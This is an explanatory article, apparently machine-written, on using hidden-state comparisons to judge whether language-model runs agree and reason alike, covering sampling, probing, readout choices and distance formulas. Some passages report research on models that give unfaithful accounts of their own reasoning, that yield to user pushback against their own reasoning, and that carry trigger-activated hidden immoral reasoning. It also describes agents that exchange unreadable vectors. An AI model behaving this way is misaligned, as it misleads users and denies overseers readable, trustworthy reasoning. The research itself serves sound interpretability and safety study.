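# Comparing hidden states to judge whether language-model instances agree and reason alike

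## Background: instances, hidden states and three kinds of agreement

Hidden-state comparison is a proposed way to check whether several runs of a language model, or several different models, agree. A language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. To produce each piece, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that don't appear in the output. The check measures the distance between the hidden states from two runs and treats a small distance as a sign of agreement.

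Researchers compare hidden states because ten runs of a model on one question can produce ten different texts. Some give the same answer for different reasons, while others differ only in wording. *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) uses the comparison to choose among the answers from such runs. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses it to see whether repeated runs of an agent, a model that searches and acts over many steps, have settled into similar behaviour. It is much less certain that two runs with similar hidden states have reasoned alike.

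### From tokens to hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual design, the transformer. The model first looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes the vector at every position in two steps. An attention block adds a weighted mixture of information from that position and the ones before it. A feed-forward block then adds a further correction, which it computes from that position's vector alone. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the whole update as a sum:

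state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

This running total is the hidden state, also called the activation. There is one for each layer at each token position, so a run produces a grid of vectors. In Llama-3.1-70B, the main model in Mehta and Datta's experiments, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers and the layers run from 0 (the looked-up vectors) to 80. A run of a thousand tokens therefore produces more than 660 million numbers, and anyone comparing two runs has to choose which numbers to use.

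A language model computes its next-token scores directly from the last layer's state only. It normalises this state, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Earlier layers already hold part of the result, but the final matrix decodes it poorly. Lombardo and colleagues trained a linear map for each layer of eight models and used it to predict the model's eventual top token. In two 32-billion-parameter models with vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens, the prediction from the first layer was correct at about 20% of positions.

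### Sampling and instances

At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one. In sampling, the procedure picks at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen three times in ten on average. The procedure adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next probabilities from the longer text.

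A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The procedure divides all scores by the temperature before applying softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, but 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the procedure always takes the top token. Mehta and Datta found that repeated runs were identical at temperature 0, usefully varied at 0.5 and much noisier at 1.0. One different draw early on can change the rest of the text, because each token depends on the ones before it.

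An instance is one running copy of a language model with its own context and random sampling. The context is all the text the copy takes as input, including the prompt and its own output so far. Two instances may use the same weights, which are the numbers set during training, or come from different models.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that the hidden state at a position depends only on that token and the tokens before it. Two instances with the same weights and the same prompt therefore have identical states throughout the prompt and the reply until the first token on which they differ. They sample that token from the same probabilities, so they diverge only by chance. Identical states before that token are not evidence of agreement, because the states could not have differed.

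### Which instances share coordinates

A layer's hidden states are points in a representation space. Subtracting one instance's point from another's makes sense only if both are measured along the same axes, which depends on how the two instances are related.

In the simplest case, the instances have the same weights and the same prompt. Mehta and Datta ran each of 100 questions ten times at temperature 0.5 and compared the runs at the same step. The weights determine the axes of the hidden states, so the axes are the same in every run and the hidden states can be compared directly.

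The axes also stay the same when one model gets different wordings or roles, for example when one copy has to solve a problem and another has to criticise the solution. Jiang and colleagues gave a model up to twelve versions of a prompt that worded the question identically and varied only the instructions on how to explain the reasoning. However, the states of two such instances differ before either has written a word, because their prompts differ, and the fiftieth token of one run need not correspond to the fiftieth token of the other. Subtracting one state from the other is still mathematically valid, but the result reflects the prompts as well as the replies.

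Hidden states can be compared between a model and its fine-tuned version, but how well is a matter of degree. Fine-tuning means training a model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of texts, which shifts the weights. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, subtracted the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, position by position, over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model tuned on false facts about cake baking, the difference decoded to words such as "culinary". *Delta Activations* (2025) uses the same subtraction to give each fine-tuned model a vector, and models with similar training get vectors that are close together. Both methods depend on fine-tuning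 not scrambling the axes of the hidden states.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's hidden states. For each token, they scaled the original and fine-tuned models' states to equal length, took the squared distance between them, and divided it by the typical spread among the original model's states on neutral prompts. On this scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as that spread. They applied the measure to four models that had been lightly fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The median shift was between 0.09 and 0.18 on neutral prompts, and between 0.26 and 0.72 on prompts about the secret-word game.

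The same group also had a tool that describes a model's hidden states in words and reconstructs the states from the description. The tool was built for the original models but still worked on the light fine-tunes, with a marked loss only for the largest model. It was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version further trained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. So direct comparison is reasonable after light tuning but needs to be tested first after heavy retraining.

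Unrelated models do not share coordinates, and their hidden states often differ in length, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) avoids this problem by describing each state through its alignment with a fixed set of reference texts.

Hidden states from two models may not be directly comparable even when the vectors have equal length. A theorem in *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that one can rotate all the vectors inside a transformer by any amount, adjust the weights to undo the rotation wherever the model uses the vectors, and get exactly the same output. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the direction of the axes. Suppose one model stores a meaning as the vector (1, 0), and a second model, identical except for a quarter turn, stores it as (0, 1). The two vectors are at right angles,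 so their cosine similarity, a score of how nearly two vectors point the same way, is 0 even though the models compute the same thing.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small model with 512 numbers per hidden state. The copies differed only in the random seed used in training. The rotation between one copy's axes and another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. With 512 numbers, the cosine similarity between a vector and a randomly rotated version of it averages 0 and is rarely above 0.1 or below -0.1, so two copies with the same state in different axes would look unrelated.

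McCann also repaired the mismatch by fitting one rotation per pair of copies on a single batch of text. Before the rotation, a tool trained to reconstruct one copy's states did worse on another copy's states than guessing their average. Afterward, it recovered 85% to 99% of their variance.

It is still an open question whether a rotation is enough for large models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) also allowed stretching and shifting when mapping the final states of one independent model onto those of another. The second model's output stage could then produce text from the first model's states for some pairs of models, but not for many others. Other methods compare how each model arranges the same inputs, without mapping one model's coordinates onto the other's. The best known are centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA).

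### Answers, written steps and internal processing

People often want to compare models' reasoning, which models often write out. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three cars in a car park and two more arriving. The model writes that there are 3 cars already, that 2 more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives 5 as the answer.

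Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for one question and takes the most frequent final answer, ignoring the steps that led to it. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of grade-school maths problems. The method assumes that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect chains tend to reach different answers.

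Whole texts, including their reasoning steps, can be compared using external embeddings. An external embedding is a single vector that a separate encoder model computes from a finished text. Minder and colleagues used a small encoder, Qwen3 Embedding, to measure how closely generated text resembled a model's fine-tuning data. Because the same encoder processes every text, the vectors always share a coordinate system, even when the texts come from unrelated models. But the encoder receives only the text, not the hidden states of the model that produced it.

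These comparisons can give different results, as in this example. A theatre has 12 rows of 15 seats, and 4 of the rows are closed. How many seats are open? Three instances answer as follows.

| Instance | Written steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − 4 = 8 open rows; 8 × 15 = 120 | 120 |
| B | 12 × 15 = 180 seats in all; 4 × 15 = 60 closed; 180 − 60 = 120 | 120 |
| C | 12 × 15 = 170 seats in all; 4 × 15 = 60 closed; 170 − 60 = 110 | 110 |

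Answer agreement means that two instances give the same final answer. A and B both answer 120, so a majority vote would return that number. Reasoning consistency means that two instances reach their answers by the same or compatible steps. In their written steps, B and C follow the same method, and C gets a different answer only because of a slip in the first multiplication. A uses a different method from B, though their steps are compatible in the sense that both are valid. Someone who wants the right number of seats should group A with B, but someone who wants to know how the instances approach such problems has more reason to group B with C.

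Neither kind of agreement guarantees a correct answer. On 21 of the 94 questions that Mehta and Datta could analyse, the runs mostly settled on one answer and were nearly always wrong.

Two instances can also agree in internal processing, meaning that they carry out similar computations, whatever they write. Written steps are evidence of this, but they can mislead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 internally using two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

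In another test, the researchers gave the model a calculation it could not easily do and a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the hint, writing steps that led to it. Similarly, two instances could both write B's three lines word for word, one by multiplying and subtracting, the other by working backwards from a 120 that someone had put in its prompt.

In 2025, tracing a computation like this took Anthropic's researchers a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and captured only a fraction of what the model had computed. Activation similarity, a score of how close two instances' hidden states are, takes a computer almost no time by comparison, but it is an unreliable substitute because things other than shared processing can also raise it. In the theatre question, the score for A and B could be high because both instances are about to write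 120, and the score for B and C could be high because their texts are nearly the same.

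## Why compare activations instead of output text

Every model run produces text, which is easy to compare, so comparing hidden states is worth the extra work only if they show something about agreement that the text doesn't.

### Answers that are hard to match

Self-consistency counts votes, so it needs a rule for when two answers are the same. The rule is simple for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but two treatment plans for one patient will almost never match word for word, even if a doctor would act on them the same way. A vote over ten such plans would probably give each plan one vote. Wang and Yang (2026) acknowledge this limit in *The Consistency Illusion*, which measures agreement among medical agents. Their method matches answer options, so it would need changes to handle free-form tasks such as drafting a treatment plan.

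Identical wording can also hide disagreement. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to "Go learn Torch before debugging it". The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, a modern software library, but the lead meant an old codebase written for PyTorch's predecessor, Lua Torch. The mismatch doesn't show in their conversation because each relied on background that neither mentioned.

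Liu and colleagues planted misunderstandings of this kind in 300 test dialogues and asked nine models to write multiple-choice questions that would expose them. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5% on F1, which combines the share of its questions that hit a planted misunderstanding with the share of planted misunderstandings it found. The group traced the difficulty to private context that never comes up in the dialogue.

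### Equal answers, different reasons

Agents may give identical answers for different reasons. In one of Wang and Yang's examples, three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat, but they explain the choice by three mutually incompatible drug mechanisms.

To measure such cases, Wang and Yang built CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment), a set of scores comparing the written reasoning of agents that chose the same answer. Three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered 500 questions from MedQA, a medical exam set, and 499 from MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options per question. The copies then debated for one round and answered again. CARA splits each agent's reasoning into steps and pairs every step with its best match in another agent's reasoning. A model flags pairs whose steps contradict each other, and the cosine similarity of the steps' external embeddings measures how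 close the steps are in meaning.

| | MedQA, before debate | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step pairs that contradict | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Similarity of reasoning | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |

After the debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasoning became less alike. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. The debate had almost no effect on accuracy.

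The drop in contradictions may be an artefact. Debate left about 15% of the questions, mostly hard ones, without a majority answer, and CARA skips these questions. When Wang and Yang gave them the worst possible score, the debating agents had more contradictions than agents that had never debated. The loss of similarity is better supported, though not on every benchmark. On MedThink-Bench, a combined score of similarity and contradiction was lower for debating agents than for agents that voted independently, and a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B gave the same result. On MedQA, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

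Low similarity also does not always mean conflict. Wang and Yang categorized the 50 least similar cases in which the debating agents still reached the correct MedQA answer. In 23 of them, the agents took different paths that did not contradict each other, like instances A and B in the theatre question. In 11, an agent adopted the majority answer without giving any reasoning, and only 2 involved conflicting facts.

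In content moderation, agreement for different reasons may even be a good sign. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave 1,000 social media comments to five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, each prompted to stress a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each comment and wrote a justification. Wawer and Chudziak counted a decision as agreed if at least four copies made it, and the justifications as similar if the average cosine similarity of their external embeddings was at least 0.72. They then compared the results with how much human annotators had disagreed about each comment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

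| | Similar justifications | Different justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agree | 41 comments, human disagreement 0.59 | 197 comments, human disagreement 0.34 |
| Agents disagree | 127 comments, human disagreement 0.81 | 635 comments, human disagreement 0.73 |

When the agents agreed, their reasons differed 83% of the time, and humans were least divided on the comments where this happened. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) reports an earlier study of 600 comments that found the same pattern, with 118 agreements for different reasons and 24 for similar ones. Perhaps a decision is easy when several separate arguments support it.

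The exact split depends on the 0.72 cutoff, and the prompts pushed the agents towards different justifications. The four-way grouping predicted human disagreement better than similarity alone, but this advantage disappeared when Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents the same prompt. So the result may not hold for repeated runs of a single prompt.

The medical and moderation studies both show that counting answers is not enough. But they compare text with text, so they don't show that hidden states would do better.

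### Alternatives missing from the text

A stronger reason to compare activations is that output text records only the sampled tokens. If one instance writes "yes" with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.99, their transcripts look the same whenever both write "yes".

These lost alternatives often matter. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from four open-weight reasoning models, using prompts that tested behaviours such as refusing a request or siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and the test, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to the behaviour in some responses but not in others. On one prompt, a model complied 70% of the time after the opening "Okay, so I need to", but only 40% after "Alright, so I need to". *Forking Paths in Neural Text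 Generation* (2024) likewise reports that GPT-3.5's confidence in a final answer can jump from low to high after a single token.

To get these percentages, Kortukov and colleagues cut each response after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from hidden states, to predict the same percentages from a single hidden state at the end of each sentence. The probe identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and the behaviour. A hidden state partway through a response therefore carries information about how the response is likely to end.

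Hidden states can carry information about solutions that the model doesn't output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined tasks with more than one correct solution and found that the states before the output held more information about an unused correct path than about an incorrect decoy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes could find the correct answer in a model's hidden states while the model was writing a wrong one.

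Such signals do not prove that the model considered the alternatives. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the model may have worked out where each option leads, but the state may also only describe the task, from which the options follow, or the decoder that reads the state may have learned to reconstruct the options itself.

### Reasoning that parts from the answer

A model's written reasoning and final answer can also disagree within a single run. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then pushed back eight times, for example by expressing doubt, appealing to experts or suggesting a wrong answer. In one case, the question was where in the throat tonsillar tissue is found, and the right answer was C. After "Are you sure?", the model's reasoning again concluded C, but its reply gave D.

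Li and colleagues studied questions that the model first got right and later got wrong. They used a language model to read only the reasoning and extract the answer it reached. On two multiple-choice sets, the reasoning still reached the correct answer in about half of the cases when the final answer first turned wrong (34 of 67 and 20 of 40). With the model's thinking mode off, the figure was only 13% to 15%, although the model gave in more than twice as often. The figure was 32% on grade-school maths problems, where the answer is the last step of the reasoning, but this is based on 25 cases. GPT-4o checked 100 of the mismatches between reasoning and answer. Its answer matched the original extraction in 86 and differed in 1, and it found no clear answer in 13.

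Li and colleagues also measured the probabilities of the answer letters right after the reasoning. In 84% of the mismatches, the correct letter was the most likely one at that point, even though the model's reply gave a wrong one. The group proposes that the user's wrong suggestion influenced the reply as the model wrote it.

An instance that gives in like this would have a different final answer from one that keeps the right answer, but their reasoning would match, and their letter probabilities just after the reasoning probably would too.

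### The main objection: hidden states are a function of the text

The case for hidden states faces a basic objection. With fixed weights, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position:

hₜ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ),

where hₜ is the state at position t, x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far and f is the computation that the weights define. Sampling is random, but its results are themselves tokens and so appear in the text. Anything that someone can learn from a hidden state, they could in principle learn from the tokens by running the model on them. Kortukov and colleagues did this when they had the model finish each partial response ten times, and the probe only estimated the result at lower cost.

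Information theory makes the point precise. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality is a theorem about any function f:

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

A model computes its hidden states from the full context, so the states cannot hold more information than the context about anything of interest, such as whether the reasoning is sound. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this limit in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to question the whole practice of probing. They studied BERT, an earlier model that turns sentences into vectors. If no two sentences give the same vectors, one can in principle recover a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. Searching them for extra knowledge of grammar then makes no sense.

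Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the vectors were unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for the kind of transformer that generates text. Under standard training conditions, two different prompts give different final states with probability one. They also found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models.

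An algorithm can recover the exact text from the hidden states at every position of one layer. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the observed state, keeps that token, and repeats this at the next position.

The activation distance between two instances measures how differently the model represents their texts, which include everything in each instance's context, such as private instructions, documents and messages from other agents. Suppose two instances both write "I'll learn Torch first", but one has a prompt about the old codebase and the other has a prompt about PyTorch. An external embedding of the two replies would be identical, but the hidden states would differ. This difference could alert an observer that "Torch" refers to different things in the two replies. However, an observer who had both prompts could find this out by reading them,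 and irrelevant differences between prompts would also make the hidden states differ.

The same result means that an agent that shares its hidden states at every position, so that others can check for agreement, also reveals its private prompt. Sharing a single final state is safer for now. That state identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from it to future work.

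### Why hidden states can still be useful

Holding information is different from making it easy to use. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. They fix a set V of prediction methods that the reader can use, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that X gives about Y is then

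I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error that a method in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with X. The error is a logarithmic score, measured here in bits.

Suppose half of all runs end in a refusal. Without further information, the uncertainty about whether a run ends in a refusal is 1 bit. A linear classifier that predicts refusals from word counts with 60% accuracy and 60% confidence reduces this to 0.97 bits. One that uses hidden states, with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence, reduces it to 0.47 bits. The word counts therefore provide 0.03 bits of usable information and the hidden states 0.53, even though the model computed the hidden states from the text.

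Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can create it. A language model's hidden states are the product of a great deal of computation on its context, and they may hold the result in a form that a simple distance measure can detect. Pimentel and colleagues accept that representations can make information easier to extract, and urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly.

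However, information is not always easier to extract from hidden states. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) found that with very little training data, high-dimensional vectors such as BERT's can provide less usable information than guessing from category frequencies.

Any benefit from comparing activations has to be shown against simpler methods. Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's vectors to predict the grammatical links between words in eleven languages. The vectors gave at most 12% more information than fixed word vectors that ignore context. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter test by measuring what a representation adds to a baseline that the classifier already has. To justify comparing activations, one would first give the classifier an external embedding of the text, then check whether adding the activation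 distance improves its predictions. For a fair test, the encoder that produces the embedding should get the same context as the model, including any private prompt.

### Models that reason without text

Observers can't compare reasoning by reading text when models don't write their steps down. A continuous-thought model, for example, reasons without sampling tokens. It feeds the hidden state it has just computed back in as the next input, in place of a token's vector. It repeats this several times before writing an answer, so an observer can read only the question and the answer.

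In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested whether such a model can reason differently while giving similar answers. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 10,000 stories about moral choices and built in two trigger tokens. The first was meant to switch the hidden reasoning from moral to immoral, and the second let immoral reasoning affect the output. The share of moral outputs was 94.2% without either trigger, 91.7% with only the first, and 12.4% with both.

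A probe could still tell apart the runs with similar outputs. Ramjee trained it to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second, then tested whether it could distinguish runs with only the first trigger from runs with neither. It was right 89.4% of the time on the first of six reasoning vectors but only 58.3% on the last, where chance was 50%. The vectors from the two kinds of run thus grew more alike as the model approached its answer.

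In both comparisons, though, only one side's prompt contained the first trigger. The probe may have detected the trigger rather than the immoral reasoning, which is the private-prompt problem again.

Agents can also exchange internal vectors instead of messages. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentMAS, a system in which a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Each reasons for up to 80 steps by feeding its last-layer hidden states back in as input, then passes on its key-value cache, the stored vectors that attention uses to look up earlier positions. Only the solver writes text.

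Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives and used 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text. With Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it used 490 tokens instead of 2,085 at about the same accuracy (98.8% against 99.1%). These savings give developers a reason to adopt such systems, but the systems leave no messages that someone could read to check whether the critic agreed with the planner.

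Here too, the starting prompts and the weights determine every vector, so the vectors contain nothing that someone couldn't recompute. But when the agents don't write out their steps, an observer who wants to compare their reasoning has to work with the vectors or make the agents write them out.

### Access to the model

Comparing hidden states requires running the model where its internal values can be read, which in practice means having the weights. Many leading models are available only through their inputs and outputs, as *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* notes. Li and colleagues could measure the answer-letter probabilities only in the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Wawer and Chudziak needed only text, so they could repeat their moderation test on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a closed model.

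One workaround is to run a closed model's text through an open model and compare the open model's hidden states. These show how the open model processes the text, not what the closed model computed while generating it. They also don't reflect any part of the closed model's prompt that wasn't given to the open model.

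## Turning a run into a vector and measuring distance

To compare two runs, researchers reduce each run's grid of hidden states to a readout by choosing a layer and one or more token positions, and sometimes averaging. They then choose a distance formula. A similarity of 0.95 means little without these details, because another readout of the same two runs could give 0.4.

### Which token positions

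The simplest vector for a run is the hidden state at its last token. Attention lets this position draw on everything before it, so its state can reflect the whole run. But the state also depends on how the run ends. If one response finishes with a number and another with a polite closing sentence, their last states will differ even if the responses otherwise agree.

Jiang and colleagues prompted the model to end its response with a fixed phrase and an answer letter, and they took the hidden state just before the letter. The fixed phrase makes the preceding words the same in every run, which removes some irrelevant variation. They generated all the responses first, then ran each one through the model again up to that point, so they didn't need to save any states during generation.

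The drawback is that the hidden state just before an answer largely reflects what the model is preparing to write. In the theatre question, this readout could make B and C look different even though they share a method.

Another option is to average the states over all T generated tokens:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared this average with single tokens. They gave 1,024 picture captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. The model wrote 128 tokens per caption, and they tried several ways of turning its final-layer states into one vector. They tested whether captions of similar pictures got similar vectors, using an image model's vectors for the pictures as the reference. They scored the match with a version of CKA on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

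| Readout | Match with the pictures |
|---|---|
| Mean over generated tokens | 0.41 |
| Largest value of each number over generated tokens | 0.35 |
| Mean weighted by attention | 0.29 |
| Best single generated token | 0.29 |
| Mean over prompt tokens | 0.18 |

The mean scored higher than even the best single token position. When the group shuffled which picture went with which caption, the benefit of averaging disappeared, so averaging alone doesn't raise the score. Results were similar for maths and science problems, with vectors of the correct solutions as the reference. A mixture of the beginning, middle and end of a response matched the solutions better than any one of these parts.

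The last token's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with the picture's ten nearest neighbours by only 3%, compared with 12% for the mean. However, the group cut every response off at 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, so this result is weak evidence about the last token of a finished response.

The experiment shows that the mean captures what a text is about well, which is different from how the model reasoned. The mean also ignores order. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the generated tokens and ran the scrambled text through the model again, the score fell but stayed above chance, even though scrambled text no longer contains a line of reasoning.

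They also averaged the vectors of three runs on the same caption, and the average matched the pictures better than any single run did. They conclude that the runs captured complementary parts of the same content. Two runs can therefore be some distance apart without disagreeing.

Using one vector per reasoning step preserves the order of the steps. Mehta and Datta compared agents this way, and Kortukov and colleagues took a state at the end of each sentence. But it can be hard to decide which steps to compare. In the theatre question, A's first step is 12 − 4 = 8 and B's is 12 × 15 = 180, so comparing first steps would make the two instances look further apart than they are. Matching each step with the most similar one in the other run, as CARA does, avoids this. However, it also raises the similarity of unrelated runs, because the most similar of several steps is always at least as similar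 as one picked at random.

### Which layer

Layer 0 holds only the looked-up token vectors, without context, so it differs between runs that write "8" and "eight" but not between runs that use "bank" in different senses. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) leaves this layer out of its main measure because changes in it reflect only a change of token. The next few layers still mostly reflect the wording, since each layer only adds a correction to the running total. The last layer is biased toward predicting the next token, because the model computes its next-token scores from it.

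Middle layers are a common compromise. Jiang and colleagues tried up to five depths, from 10% to 90% of the way through the model. With raw activations, the layer halfway through gave the best accuracy in three of four models, and a layer a quarter of the way through was best in the smallest. They chose the layer using half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Without that split, reporting the best of five layers would exaggerate the result.

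But middle layers are not always best. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that mix two languages, such as an English sentence with Korean words in it. The researchers measured whether the states for a mixed question were closer to those for the English version or the translation. The result depended on which language supplied the grammar. This effect was small in early layers and strongest in the top 30% of layers.

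Wang and colleagues likewise found that late layers did well for generated tokens, while middle layers were best for prompt tokens. They did not determine why. Averaging over all layers did about as well as the best single layer, so it is a reasonable first choice when the best layer is unknown.

### Raw activations or sparse features

The numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret one at a time, because each usually takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the state as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. In its basic form it has two steps:

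z = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = V z + c

Here h is the hidden state, z is the longer list, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second step uses z to compute ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts W, b, V and c so that ĥ is close to h while few entries of z are above zero. Researchers hope each entry of z, called a feature, then stands for one recognisable concept.

Jiang and colleagues used autoencoders with more than 10,000 features, of which only about 100 were active just before the answer. Cosine similarity then mostly measures how many active features two runs share. If each run has 100 equally strong active features and the two share 60 of them, the similarity is 0.6.

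The choice between raw activations and features can change the result. Jiang and colleagues took questions on which twelve runs had split about evenly between two answers, and used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge which group had reasoned more coherently. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the group with more similar features matched DeepSeek-R1's choice 92.8% of the time, while the group with more similar raw activations matched it 48.3% of the time. The two measures must therefore have selected different groups on at least 44% of these questions.

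Sparse features also have drawbacks. Rebuilding the state from them always loses some information, and every layer of every model needs its own autoencoder. For three of their four models, Jiang and colleagues had to use autoencoders trained on the original model rather than on the instruction-tuned version they were testing.

### Formulas for distance

The formula for the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

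cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where d is the number of entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference:

‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (u_d − v_d)²)

The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 5 units apart, because the second is twice as long. Scaling all vectors to length 1 makes the two measures rank pairs in the same order, since the squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(u, v).

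For n runs, the usual summary is the mean similarity over all pairs:

S = (sum of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs i < j) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Ten runs have 45 pairs. Jiang and colleagues used this formula to score each group of runs with the same answer.

The mean similarity, S, can hide separate groups of runs. Suppose ten runs form two groups of five, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. Twenty of the 45 pairs are within a group, so S is 0.44. Ten runs with a similarity of 0.44 between every pair get the same score, although they don't form separate groups. Someone checking for agreement should therefore also look at the individual pairs.

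### The component that all hidden states share

Unrelated hidden states often have a high cosine similarity because they share a large common component. Researchers call this anisotropy. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, although they agree only in the first number. Centering subtracts the average over many other runs from each vector. If that average is (10, 0, 0), centering leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

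The effect can be just as large in real models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that random pairs of states in the layers it examined had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 in one model and up to 0.99 in several others.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured the common component by computing an average state for each token in the vocabulary, then finding the centre of these averages. In the last layer of GPT-2, the centre was 379 units from zero, and a typical token's average was about 0.3 times that far from the centre. Two token averages that shared only this component would have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.92. In the early and middle layers, the ratio was about 0.8, which gives a cosine of 0.61, so the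 same cosine means different things in different layers.

Researchers first described the problem in token embeddings, the vectors that represent the vocabulary. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers thought in 2019 that these vectors occupied a narrow cone. Work from 2021 showed that the vectors are spread almost evenly around a centre that has shifted away from zero. If hidden states behave similarly, subtracting their centre should remove most of the problem. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centering reduced the average similarity between cluster centres of one small model's activations from 0.362 to 0.002.

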